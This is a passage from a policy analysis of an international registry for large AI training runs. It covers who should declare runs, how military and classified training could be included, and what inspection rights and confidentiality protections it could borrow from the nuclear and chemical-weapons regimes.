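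The named customer may also not be the developer, since a developer can rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company. The cloud company therefore has to find out who ultimately uses the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the American rule also covers remote access used to train models that a customer then provides to a restricted company. A registry would need a similar provision for developers that hire another firm to train their models.

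Some cloud companies have a stake in the developers they would report on. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. When a developer trains in its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, the registry has no outside cloud company to ask and would need records from electricity suppliers or chip sellers instead.

Cloud companies could send their reports to the host state, which has power over any site in its territory, whoever operates it. Norway would receive the American company's report and forward it with the run's number. If the host state is not in the treaty, the cloud company's home state could collect the report instead.

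### Hosts outside the treaty

If Finland had not joined, Canada would still declare the full run under the home-state rule, including the part trained in Finland, but the international body would have no right to visit the data centre there. The Netherlands could require the Dutch cloud company to hand over its records, as long as Finnish law allowed it. Canada could also forbid its developers to rent from any company that didn't agree by contract to keep records and admit inspectors.

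The problem is harder if the developer's own country stays out of the agreement. If the run is split between data centres in Norway, Sweden and Finland, for example, those three countries would have to declare it themselves. They could require every customer making a large rental to state the total size of its run and list the other sites. The country with the largest share of the run would then file for all three. This rule is too unstable for normal use, but it would be useful as a fallback.

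### Taiwan and a host of disputed status

Taiwan is a plausible host. In May 2025 Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn announced a data centre there with 10,000 Blackwell chips. At 40% utilisation the chips could perform about 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, as much as the Swedish site in the example. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to any treaty that treated it as one.

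The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked around this problem in Taiwan since 1971. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in October 1971, and the IAEA did the same in December, the month a safeguards agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA took effect. The agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material, but treats the relationship as non-governmental and uses the name "Taiwan, China".

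American influence helped make the arrangement work. The United States supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel, and in 1988 it pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor because it suspected a weapons programme. The United States has similar influence over data centres that depend on American chip designs.

China did not join the IAEA until 1984, so it had no vote when the agency made the arrangement. That would be hard to repeat, because China would help negotiate any useful AI treaty from the start and could block a similar clause. It might accept a clause that let "competent authorities" supply technical records without calling them a government, since it has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades.

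The home-state rule makes the dispute over Taiwan's status less important. If the Canadian developer rented chips in Taiwan, Canada would declare the run and identify the site by its address, so Taiwan would not have to sign as a state. A run by a Taiwanese developer would still need a special arrangement. The simplest would be for the company to file directly with the international body.

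## Would government and military training runs be reported?

The rules for home states and host states assume that a company trains a model for its own business. But governments also pay companies to train models for them, and they refine copies of commercial models on their own networks. A few governments own computers large enough for a frontier run. Whether a registry would include this work depends on who does it and how much defence work the treaty exempts.

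### Four cases

The simplest case is a commercial model that the armed forces adopt after it has been trained. On 31 August 2026 the US defence department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Both are custom variants of the commercial products, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*, and 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff already use the portal. OpenAI and xAI trained the underlying models for the general market, so a reporting duty on either companies or states would cover those runs.

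A company that trains a model under a classified contract is harder to cover. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing such a plan, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Companies would put a copy of a model in an accredited data centre and train it on secret material such as surveillance reports. Models could already read classified documents but could not be trained on them. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance.

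A company training a model under a classified government contract would know how many FLOP it had used, but could not lawfully tell a foreign agency without its government's permission. A reporting duty on companies would therefore need an exemption for classified work, but a duty on states could cover the run because the ministry that signed the contract can release the figure.

In the third case, a government refines a commercial model on its own network. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure platforms and cloud, according to Fortune (2026). If government staff refined a model there, its developer might never find out. A reporting duty on companies would cover only the original training run.

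Most refinement of this kind would take fairly little compute. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of intelligence reports takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still require the government to apply for approval. A ministry may also have to repeat the refinement when it changes supplier. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

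Finally, a state laboratory can train a model on state computers. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, though there is no public sign that the laboratory has used them for a training run that large. A reporting duty on companies would normally not cover such a run. But contractors manage most American national laboratories, including Livermore, so a treaty that defined "developer" broadly could cover those contractors.

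| Case | Duty on companies | Duty on states |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial run, military use later | Covers the run | Covers the run |
| Company run under a classified contract | Covers the run only if the government lets the company report | Covers the run unless the treaty exempts defence |
| Commercial model refined on a government network | Covers the original run, but usually not the refinement | Covers both, if the refinement is above the threshold and not exempt |
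| State laboratory on state computers | Covers nothing, unless the treaty includes contractors that manage laboratories | Covers the run unless the treaty exempts defence |

### What is public in the United States and China

Most public information about military AI concerns its use. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to equip American spy agencies with advanced chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to approve the money. Officials said the agencies lacked the chips to test and use the newest models, but did not mention training.

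But the same chips could also train models. If the agencies spent a third of the money on H100s at 2025 prices, they would have 96,000 of them, enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The budget alone isn't enough to tell whether the agencies will train any models.

Civilian laboratories are more open. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At the speed assumed for the Taiwanese data centre, Solstice could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The next month, President Trump ordered the department to build a platform that would, among other things, train scientific models. The government has not, however, announced a list of planned training runs.

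Chinese state laboratories have published some of their work too. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institute in Shenzhen, and Huawei described PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters that they trained on 2,048 Huawei chips. Training it on about 40 billion tokens took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That was a large run at the time, but it is weak evidence of what the laboratory could do now.

In a 2024 paper, researchers from Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT. They made it by refining a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Even at 1,000 tokens a record, one pass through the data would take only 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest proposed threshold. Because Meta publishes Llama's parameters, the researchers could do this without Meta's involvement,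 and Meta had nothing to report. The paper is evidence that Chinese military researchers refine models, but not that they carry out frontier runs.

### How existing rules treat defence

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies (*Recital 24*). It mentions only "systems", the products built on models, while the exclusions for scientific research and for development before release mention both systems and models. Companies have to notify the Commission about general-purpose models, so a company can't easily avoid reporting a large model just because an army uses a product built on it.

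A model trained only for a defence ministry is a less certain case. Article 2 also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whoever does the work for them, and a court might read that as exempting the model. National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out. A tool for tracking terrorist suspects could plausibly fall under either.

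Euratom's exemption depends partly on what is happening to the material. Article 84 of its treaty exempts material from safeguards while it is being specially processed for defence, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The same article forbids inspectors to treat materials differently because of their intended use. On that wording, uranium meant for a weapon stays under safeguards until the special processing begins.

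An AI treaty could draw a similar line at the point where a developer adds classified data. A company would then report a general pre-training run even if the armed forces had ordered the model, and only the later training on classified data would be exempt.

Article 39 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation excludes any installation in France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and any nuclear material that the French government has assigned to defence. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could exempt a training run by assigning it to defence.

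For countries without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. The committee that drafted the IAEA's standard terms therefore negotiated paragraph 14, as VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains. It lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for such a use, but the state must:

- tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that the material won't go into a bomb;
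- confirm that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes;
- agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
- keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

Under its standard terms, the IAEA must agree to these arrangements promptly, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. That makes paragraph 14 the best existing model for a limited military declaration. It has had little practical testing, since no country used it in the five decades before Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States.

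Rauf (2023) describes a fractious discussion of naval fuel at the IAEA's Board in November 2021, and asks whether states should close what he calls a "loop hole". In April 2025, China's mission to the IAEA held a workshop on the AUKUS safeguards with representatives of 33 member states, according to an IAEA circular. A military exemption in an AI treaty would need much more detailed terms from the start, or countries would argue about those terms when one of them first used the exemption.

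Paragraph 14 also does not apply to the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because it covers only countries without nuclear weapons. Neither has ever had to account to the IAEA for its military nuclear material.

Governments have accepted a stricter rule for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state had to declare all its chemical weapons, including those its army held, and destroy them. Armies may still use small amounts of the most dangerous agents to test masks and antidotes, but the state must declare the laboratories that make these agents. A state's total stock of them for all permitted purposes can't exceed one tonne.

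The convention had to cover armies because it bans the weapons themselves. For the same reason, a treaty that caps the size of training runs can't exempt military ones. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects, and providing that assurance is one of their agreement's main aims. A registry that only collects notices could still work with a military exemption, though it would give an incomplete picture of how fast a country was advancing.

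### Sites with civil and military work

Some French nuclear plants alternate between civil and defence material, while others handle both at once. Under Article 39, operators of both kinds must still describe the plant to the European Commission, which sets rules for each site. France can limit this for national security reasons if a plant handles both at once. All civil material in these plants stays in the accounts.

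A data centre could follow the same pattern. Suppose it has 40,000 H100s and a defence ministry reserves 10,000 of them in a locked hall. The operator would declare the whole building and report any civil run on the other 30,000. The reserved chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or about 190 days at 60%. If the ministry instead took over all 40,000 chips for 100 days a year, it could complete a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at 40% utilisation. The operator should therefore also declare the dates of any period reserved for the government.

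Military and civilian work may be easier to separate with AI than with uranium. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the data centres behind America's classified cloud are physically separate from commercial ones.

The treaty would have to define a military site narrowly, because governments could argue that national security requires almost any large data centre. The US Justice Department argued this about AI data centres in Mississippi, in a lawsuit over their pollution, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). A better test of whether a site is military would be whether the government has exclusive use of the chips, and for how long.

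### Are state declarations better for military runs?

In three of the four cases, a reporting duty on states can cover work that a duty on companies would miss, because the government knows about the work or can find out, and can lift the secrecy. Military reporting may also be quicker to set up than civilian reporting. The United States, for example, declared its chemical weapons long before it declared its chemical industry.

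The national authority would probably be a civilian agency with no power to demand figures from the defence ministry or the intelligence services. The treaty should therefore require each government to name an official who has that power and who signs the military part of the declaration.

The larger problem is motive. A defence ministry benefits from seeing a rival's declarations but loses some secrecy by making its own. The government that knows most about a military run therefore has the strongest reason to leave it out of its declarations, as Iraq and Syria did with their weapons programmes.

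State declarations still have one clear advantage. If only companies have to report, a state laboratory can carry out a secret run without breaking any rule. If the state has to declare the run, hiding it violates the treaty and other governments can demand an explanation, though this matters only if somebody might discover the run.

The risk of discovery differs by country. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for records of the US military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and published its findings in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Journalists in China have no comparable way to force the army to release its contracts. American negotiators could reasonably object that a duty to declare military runs would constrain the United States more than China.

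### What a government could declare without revealing the work

A government could declare that a military run exists without saying what it is for. It could file the same short notice it uses for civil runs whose details it withholds on security grounds, naming the responsible ministry instead of a developer. For projects where even this would reveal too much, the government could file a yearly total, such as three runs and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the international body would no longer get advance notice of each run.

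Governments could instead declare only their computing capacity. A ministry with 5,000 H100s could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, even at 60% utilisation, so other countries would know that it could not complete a 10^26 run on those chips within the year. Declaring a larger number of chips would be less informative, because a ministry with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete twelve such runs in a year or only run existing models to answer staff questions.

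Inspectors could check the declared capacity by counting chips, but some governments may consider their capacity too sensitive to declare. Chinese centres have largely stopped entering their newest machines in the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, so the Chinese government might resist declaring its military machines.

A government could also report when a model moves between civil and military use. Under paragraph 14, nuclear safeguards resume as soon as nuclear material returns to peaceful use (Carlson, 2021). That works for uranium because the same kilogram can't be in a submarine and a power station at once. But a model can be copied, so the army and the public can use it at the same time. A notice each time the armed forces adopted a model would also reveal little about training.

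The useful notices would be about chips and unfinished runs. If a company had declared a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP and the defence ministry took it over after 60 days, the company should report the 6 × 10^25 FLOP already used and the date of the transfer. The state would then be responsible for reporting the rest. Otherwise, a company and a ministry could make a declared run disappear from the registry before it finished.

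Models can also move from military to civilian use. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a military AI system to civilian use must make sure it complies with the Act. A registry could likewise require a government to declare the original training run, with its full FLOP figure, before a company sells a model that began as a secret project. The declaration would come too late for anyone to ask questions before training, but it would correct the registry's totals and show how the state had used some of its military computing capacity.

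## Does the reporting channel change what inspectors can check?

The right to receive reports and the right to check them are separate, and a treaty has to grant both. With only the first, an international body could receive a declaration of every training run, civil and military, but would have no right to check any of them. The OECD, for example, receives developers' answers to its questionnaire but can't inspect their computers.

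### Why inspectors need the host state's consent

Officials of a foreign state or an international body can't exercise public powers on a state's territory without that state's consent. A state can give that consent in advance by joining a treaty, or case by case. A developer that reports directly to an international agency could invite inspectors to its data centre, but the host state decides whether to give them visas and let them bring in measuring equipment. If the company later refuses them entry, only the host state's courts and police can force it to let them in.

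The Canadian developer that rents computers in Norway, Sweden and Finland could report its run directly to the agency, or Canada could declare it. Either way, the agency would need Norway's consent to enter the Norwegian site.

### Inspections under Euratom and the IAEA

Euratom comes closest to access without case-by-case consent. Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the European Commission to consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its territory, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The inspector can then go wherever the check requires. The government may send officials along, but they must not delay the inspector.

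If somebody blocks an inspection, the Commission normally needs a court order, but in an emergency it can issue the order itself and ask the EU's Court of Justice to approve it afterwards. In both cases, the Commission relies on national authorities to get the inspectors in. If a government ignores a directive under Article 82 to end a company's violation, the Commission or any other member state can take that government directly to the Court.

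The Euratom Treaty sets out companies' duty to report directly to the Commission and the Commission's inspection powers in separate articles, so an AI treaty could adopt either without the other. According to *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, the Commission has its powers because European integration is supranational, and the only parallel is in EU competition law.

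The IAEA has narrower rights. Its older agreements covered only specified plants or materials. According to the IAEA, the standard terms under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover a country's whole fuel cycle, but inspectors verify the material at certain "strategic points". On a routine visit, their access is limited to those points and the plant's records. The Additional Protocol lets them visit more places to look for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice. According to the technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, national authorities in France accredit the IAEA's inspectors, whereas the Commission's inspections rest directly on the Euratom Treaty.

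The IAEA can also request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but inspectors can enter only if the state lets them in. In 1993 it asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, after its samples did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had good evidence that the declaration was false, but it could not learn what the country had left out.

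### Challenge inspections and managed access

According to India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), OPCW inspectors on routine visits to declared chemical plants can ask questions and examine records, within their mandate and any agreement covering that plant.

A challenge inspection can take place at any location in a member state, declared or not, but only another member state can request one. Members should first try to resolve doubts by consulting each other, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. If that fails, the requesting state names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

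The same site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival in the country | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that contains it |
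| 36 hours | The state brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The team gets access inside the requested boundary |

Access inside the boundary is "managed": the team and the state negotiate what inspectors see and do. The state must allow as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may take steps to protect national security, such as covering sensitive equipment, but not to hide a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way.

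For an AI registry, 108 hours would be quick enough for inspectors to reach a data centre during a 100-day training run. They could count the chips, but they would need records to learn what the chips had been used for. A bigger weakness is that governments may never use the procedure. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although members had accused each other of violations. A request is a public accusation and can embarrass the government that made it if inspectors find nothing. An AI agency should therefore be able to ask for an inspection itself, as the IAEA can.

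### What Baker and colleagues would check

Baker and colleagues propose a system in which organisations declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" here means thousands of advanced chips, and the work to declare is what they could do over several months. A cloud company would declare its cluster, and the developer renting it would declare the training run. The developer would also submit its model, data and code, though through technology that lets a verifier test them without seeing them. The verifier would have to establish that:

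- the declared models and outputs came from the declared work;
- they have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test;
- nobody used the declared clusters for large undeclared work;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

The first two checks test correctness, and the others test completeness. A registry that only collects notices could skip the check on safety properties but would need the other three. The system is roughly as reliable as its weakest check, so precise measurements at known data centres are of little use if nobody looks for unknown ones. Because smaller violations of different kinds could add up, Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each part. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would look for 5 × 10^25 FLOP at known clusters and the same amount at unknown ones.

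They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all the checks:

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips, which sign records of their work | A false description of a run, or undeclared work | Needs much better chip security, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which sample the data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
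| Sensors for power use and similar signals, with trusted computers that repeat parts of a run | More computing than declared, or results that nobody can reproduce | Has unsolved technical problems, and sensors need installing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a hidden cluster | Close to ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
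| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the declaration | Simple to start, but depends on staff being unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, with or without the country's cooperation | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

To find hidden clusters, the technical layers also rely on methods outside the data centre, such as tracking chips from the factory to their destruction.

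An agency that started work now would depend mostly on human witnesses. Many people work on each large model. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of potential witnesses could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The technical layers could eventually give more precise answers, but they would be expensive. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. Their 2025 working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

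### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more on physical inspection. Countries would report which data centres hold AI chips and how many, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether any chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set this up within a year if they had the political will, but that chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years.

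Inspectors would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. This works better for new chips than for the millions that companies already own. Searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needs only 29,000 and could be split across several smaller sites.

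Satellites can find large data centres, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that an image can show whether a data centre contains AI chips. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit a suspicious building, or get evidence from chip sales or staff.

### Accounting for the computing time

Once inspectors have located a cluster, its operator can account for the chips' time to show that no large run took place there. Suppose a site has 29,000 H100s. In 100 days they could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for training. If inspectors confirm that 60% of the chip-hours were used to answer users' questions, the rest could have performed at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site can't have completed a 10^26 FLOP run by itself in that time. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to confirm that more than 93% of the chip-hours were used for other work.

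Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to confirm what the chips were doing. A trusted data centre could repeat small parts of the declared work and compare the results, but rival governments would first have to agree on a data centre they both trusted. Inspectors could also read the code, which needs little new technology but would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

A less intrusive method is to connect chips in small groups, such as 128 chips each, with only slow links between groups. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready within a year. But the slow links might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and better distributed training methods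 could make the limits ineffective.

These methods suit an agreement that bans large runs. A registry allows large runs, so inspectors would also have to subtract the time spent on declared runs and ask about the remaining time. They couldn't impose slow links on a cluster during a declared run, and would need another way to check the run's size.

A chip count or a power reading gives inspectors the same evidence whether a company or its government sent the declaration. Neither study tests which of the two should report. Scher and Thiergart focus on states trying to hide violations, while Baker and colleagues allow the inspected party to be either a company or a government.

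### Who can answer a verifier's questions

The reporting channel matters more when a verifier needs an explanation, because different parties hold the answers.

| Who has the answer | What a verifier would ask for | Line under direct filing | Line under state declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training logs, the basis of the FLOP estimate, saved copies of the model, interviews with engineers | Direct | Through the national authority, unless the treaty allows direct contact |
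| Cloud company | Chips and hours rented, the customer's identity, power readings | Direct only if cloud companies must file too | Through the national authority of the host state or the cloud company's home state |
| State | Chip imports, building and grid permits, entry to the site | Needs a separate agreement with the state | Direct to the state that files, but not necessarily to the host state |

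Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the agency has doubts about the size of the 100-day run that began on 1 February. If the developer filed directly, the agency could ask the developer's engineers the same day. If the state filed, the national authority would have to pass on the question and then the reply. If each step took two working days, the answer would arrive six days later, including a weekend, and the run would use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The engineers' answer might also lose technical detail when relayed.

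But a treaty can let the agency contact companies directly even if governments file the reports. India declares its chemical plants through its national authority, yet OPCW inspectors can question the people who work in them. An AI treaty could likewise let the agency write to a developer's engineers and send the government a copy. It would also need a procedure for when the company doesn't answer. The agency could then ask the home state to compel a reply, whether the company or the state filed the original report.

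### Finding runs that nobody declared

Direct reporting by companies can't reveal a developer that never files a report. To find one, the agency would need chip records, whistleblowers or intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also use challenge inspections to locate chips. An agency that received reports only from companies would still need governments to share leads about developers that hadn't filed.

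Direct filing might help whistleblowers a little, because employees would already know whom to contact at the agency. Baker and colleagues recommend going further, with regular in-person meetings between verifiers and staff. Those meetings would need the government's cooperation, since an employee who passed on classified or controlled information could otherwise be prosecuted at home.

Cloud companies and host states could also provide leads. Baker and colleagues argue that these companies and states can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on their own computers or territory before an international verifier does. A treaty could require them to report it. If inspectors later found an undeclared run at a Norwegian data centre, they would ask why neither the cloud company nor Norway had reported it, and the failure to report could be a sign that one of them was involved.

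## How can an international registry protect trade secrets?

A more detailed declaration gives inspectors more to check, but a leak could also reveal more. A registry that records only who is training, when and on what scale doesn't need to hold the developer's code, training data or finished model.

### How sensitive each field is

| Field | What a rival company could learn | What a foreign government could learn | What the home government could learn |
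|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact | That the developer is planning a large run | Whom to approach or target | Little that company registers don't already show |
| Size and dates | Rough cost and likely release date | How fast the country's industry is advancing | Whom new rules would affect |
| Sites and chips | Suppliers and spare capacity | Targets for theft or sabotage | Whether the developer obeys export controls |
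| Data and methods | How to get similar results for less | The same, for its own developers | Evidence for copyright or privacy cases |
| Code and weights (the trained parameters) | How to copy the model without paying to train it | The same, including for military use | How to use the model without buying it |

Some registry fields can be calculated from others. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model's parameter count, training compute and amount of training data. Because compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, anyone who has two of these figures can work out the third. If a model has 500 billion parameters and its training used 10^26 FLOP, it must have been trained on about 33 trillion tokens. Similarly, anyone who knows that a company used 29,000 H100s for 100 days can estimate the training compute even if the registry keeps that figure secret.

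Some secrets also lose their value faster than others. A training run's start date is useful to a rival before the model's release but hardly matters two years later, while stolen code may stay useful for much longer. Under the OPCW's policy (2017), a document stays classified indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets a limit. An AI registry could instead publish the sizes and dates of training runs after a fixed period.

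### Who holds a copy

If a developer files its declaration directly with the international body, that body holds the only copy outside the company. If the developer's government makes the declaration instead, the national authority holds a copy too, and the international body still has its own unless the national authority withholds the details. Direct filing no longer has the advantage of fewer copies if the developer must also send one to its home state.

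Both national offices and the international body would be vulnerable to spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from a car parked next door. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the emails of the US Commerce Secretary, whose department would probably collect American reports. A theft from the international body could expose every country's developers, rather than just one country's.

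Reporting through governments adds a risk for foreign developers, because the government collecting the reports may support a competitor. The United Arab Emirates, for example, funds the institute that develops the Falcon models, and in 2025 it agreed to host a large data centre for OpenAI. If the host state collected full declarations, its officials could see a rival's plans. They would see much less if the state received only the cloud companies' reports of rented capacity.

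### Confidentiality rules at existing bodies

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels by how much harm a leak could do. Information is "Restricted" if its disclosure would be harmful, "Protected" if it would cause substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" if it would cause serious damage. Unpublished production technology might be Protected, while a detailed list of a plant's customers might be Highly Protected. The state that supplies the information chooses the level.

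The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets OPCW staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

However, the annex requires the OPCW to routinely send each state's annual declarations to the other members, so that they can judge its compliance. A declaration's classification governs how those governments must handle it, but doesn't stop them from receiving it. If an AI registry copied this rule, the United States and China would receive every figure in each other's declarations.

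The IAEA's standard terms let it give information about a country's safeguards only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it, and only as far as the work requires. It can publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The terms protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Britain's Additional Protocol, published by the UK Government (2018), also mentions technological secrets.

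Under Article 40 of its safeguards regulation, the European Commission applies its own security rules to everything nuclear operators file. These rules protect the information but do not reduce how much operators must file. The questionnaire for a reactor has 59 numbered entries, which cover details such as the building's layout and the routes fuel takes through it.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. According to a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must show strict necessity while a company can often block access just by claiming secrecy.

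The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) partly answers this criticism. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claim for each document, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also ask for source code, weights and the same access that the developer's employees have.

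Fines can also put trade secrets at risk, because an accused company has a right to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's documents. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, warned in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the EU's draft rules could expose source code this way. Under the final rules, the accused company gets redacted copies of the documents cited against it. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file but must not share it with the company. An international body that left fines to national regulators would not need such a procedure itself, but the regulators would.

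### A leak at the OPCW

A well-documented breach at the OPCW involved an investigation file rather than a company's secrets. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerns two former inspectors and an inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. One inspector asked university professors for an engineering study and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed his own assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

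The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019, but the investigators lacked the evidence to say who had sent it. They found that the second inspector kept discussing confidential information with OPCW staff after he left. Both men had signed secrecy agreements, and both refused to cooperate with the investigation.

Critics used leaked documents to dispute the OPCW's findings on Douma. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*, independent experts who reviewed the documents concluded that they did not undermine the OPCW's final report. An AI agency could have a similar leak if an employee believed it was ignoring a dangerous training run. The agency would therefore need a trusted internal channel for dissent as well as secrecy rules.

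### What a company could do after a leak

A company whose secrets leaked from the OPCW would depend on its government to pursue the case. The rules require the Director-General to investigate when a member state alleges a breach, but not when a company does. The government can name company representatives for the investigators to consult, and can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission if it is not satisfied with the result.

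The OPCW can discipline current staff, and it can censure former employees, refuse to rehire them or take away some of their financial entitlements. International organisations and their staff normally have immunity from national courts, but the Director-General can waive an employee's immunity after a serious breach that caused damage. The affected company might then be able to sue the employee, who would be unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss of a valuable secret. Under the confidentiality annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff.

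Companies have stronger rights against the European Commission. In the 1980s the Commission gave documents from the chemical company AKZO to a smaller competitor that had complained about it. In 1986 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to disclose them, because AKZO had not had a chance to challenge it first. But the competitor already had the documents, and the Court could not order the Commission to get them back.

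The 2026 rules for AI companies reduce this risk. The Commission must warn a company before disclosing information that the company considers confidential, and the company has a week to object. If the Commission overrules the objection, it must wait at least another week after notifying the company, which gives the company time to go to court. EU law also lets companies claim damages from the Commission, and the Euratom Treaty contains a similar right.

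An American company may also have a claim against its own government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe the owner compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised by law to protect. Under state declarations, an American developer might therefore have a remedy if the U.S. government leaked its report. It would have no such remedy if an international agency with full immunity leaked the report, whether the company or the government had submitted it.

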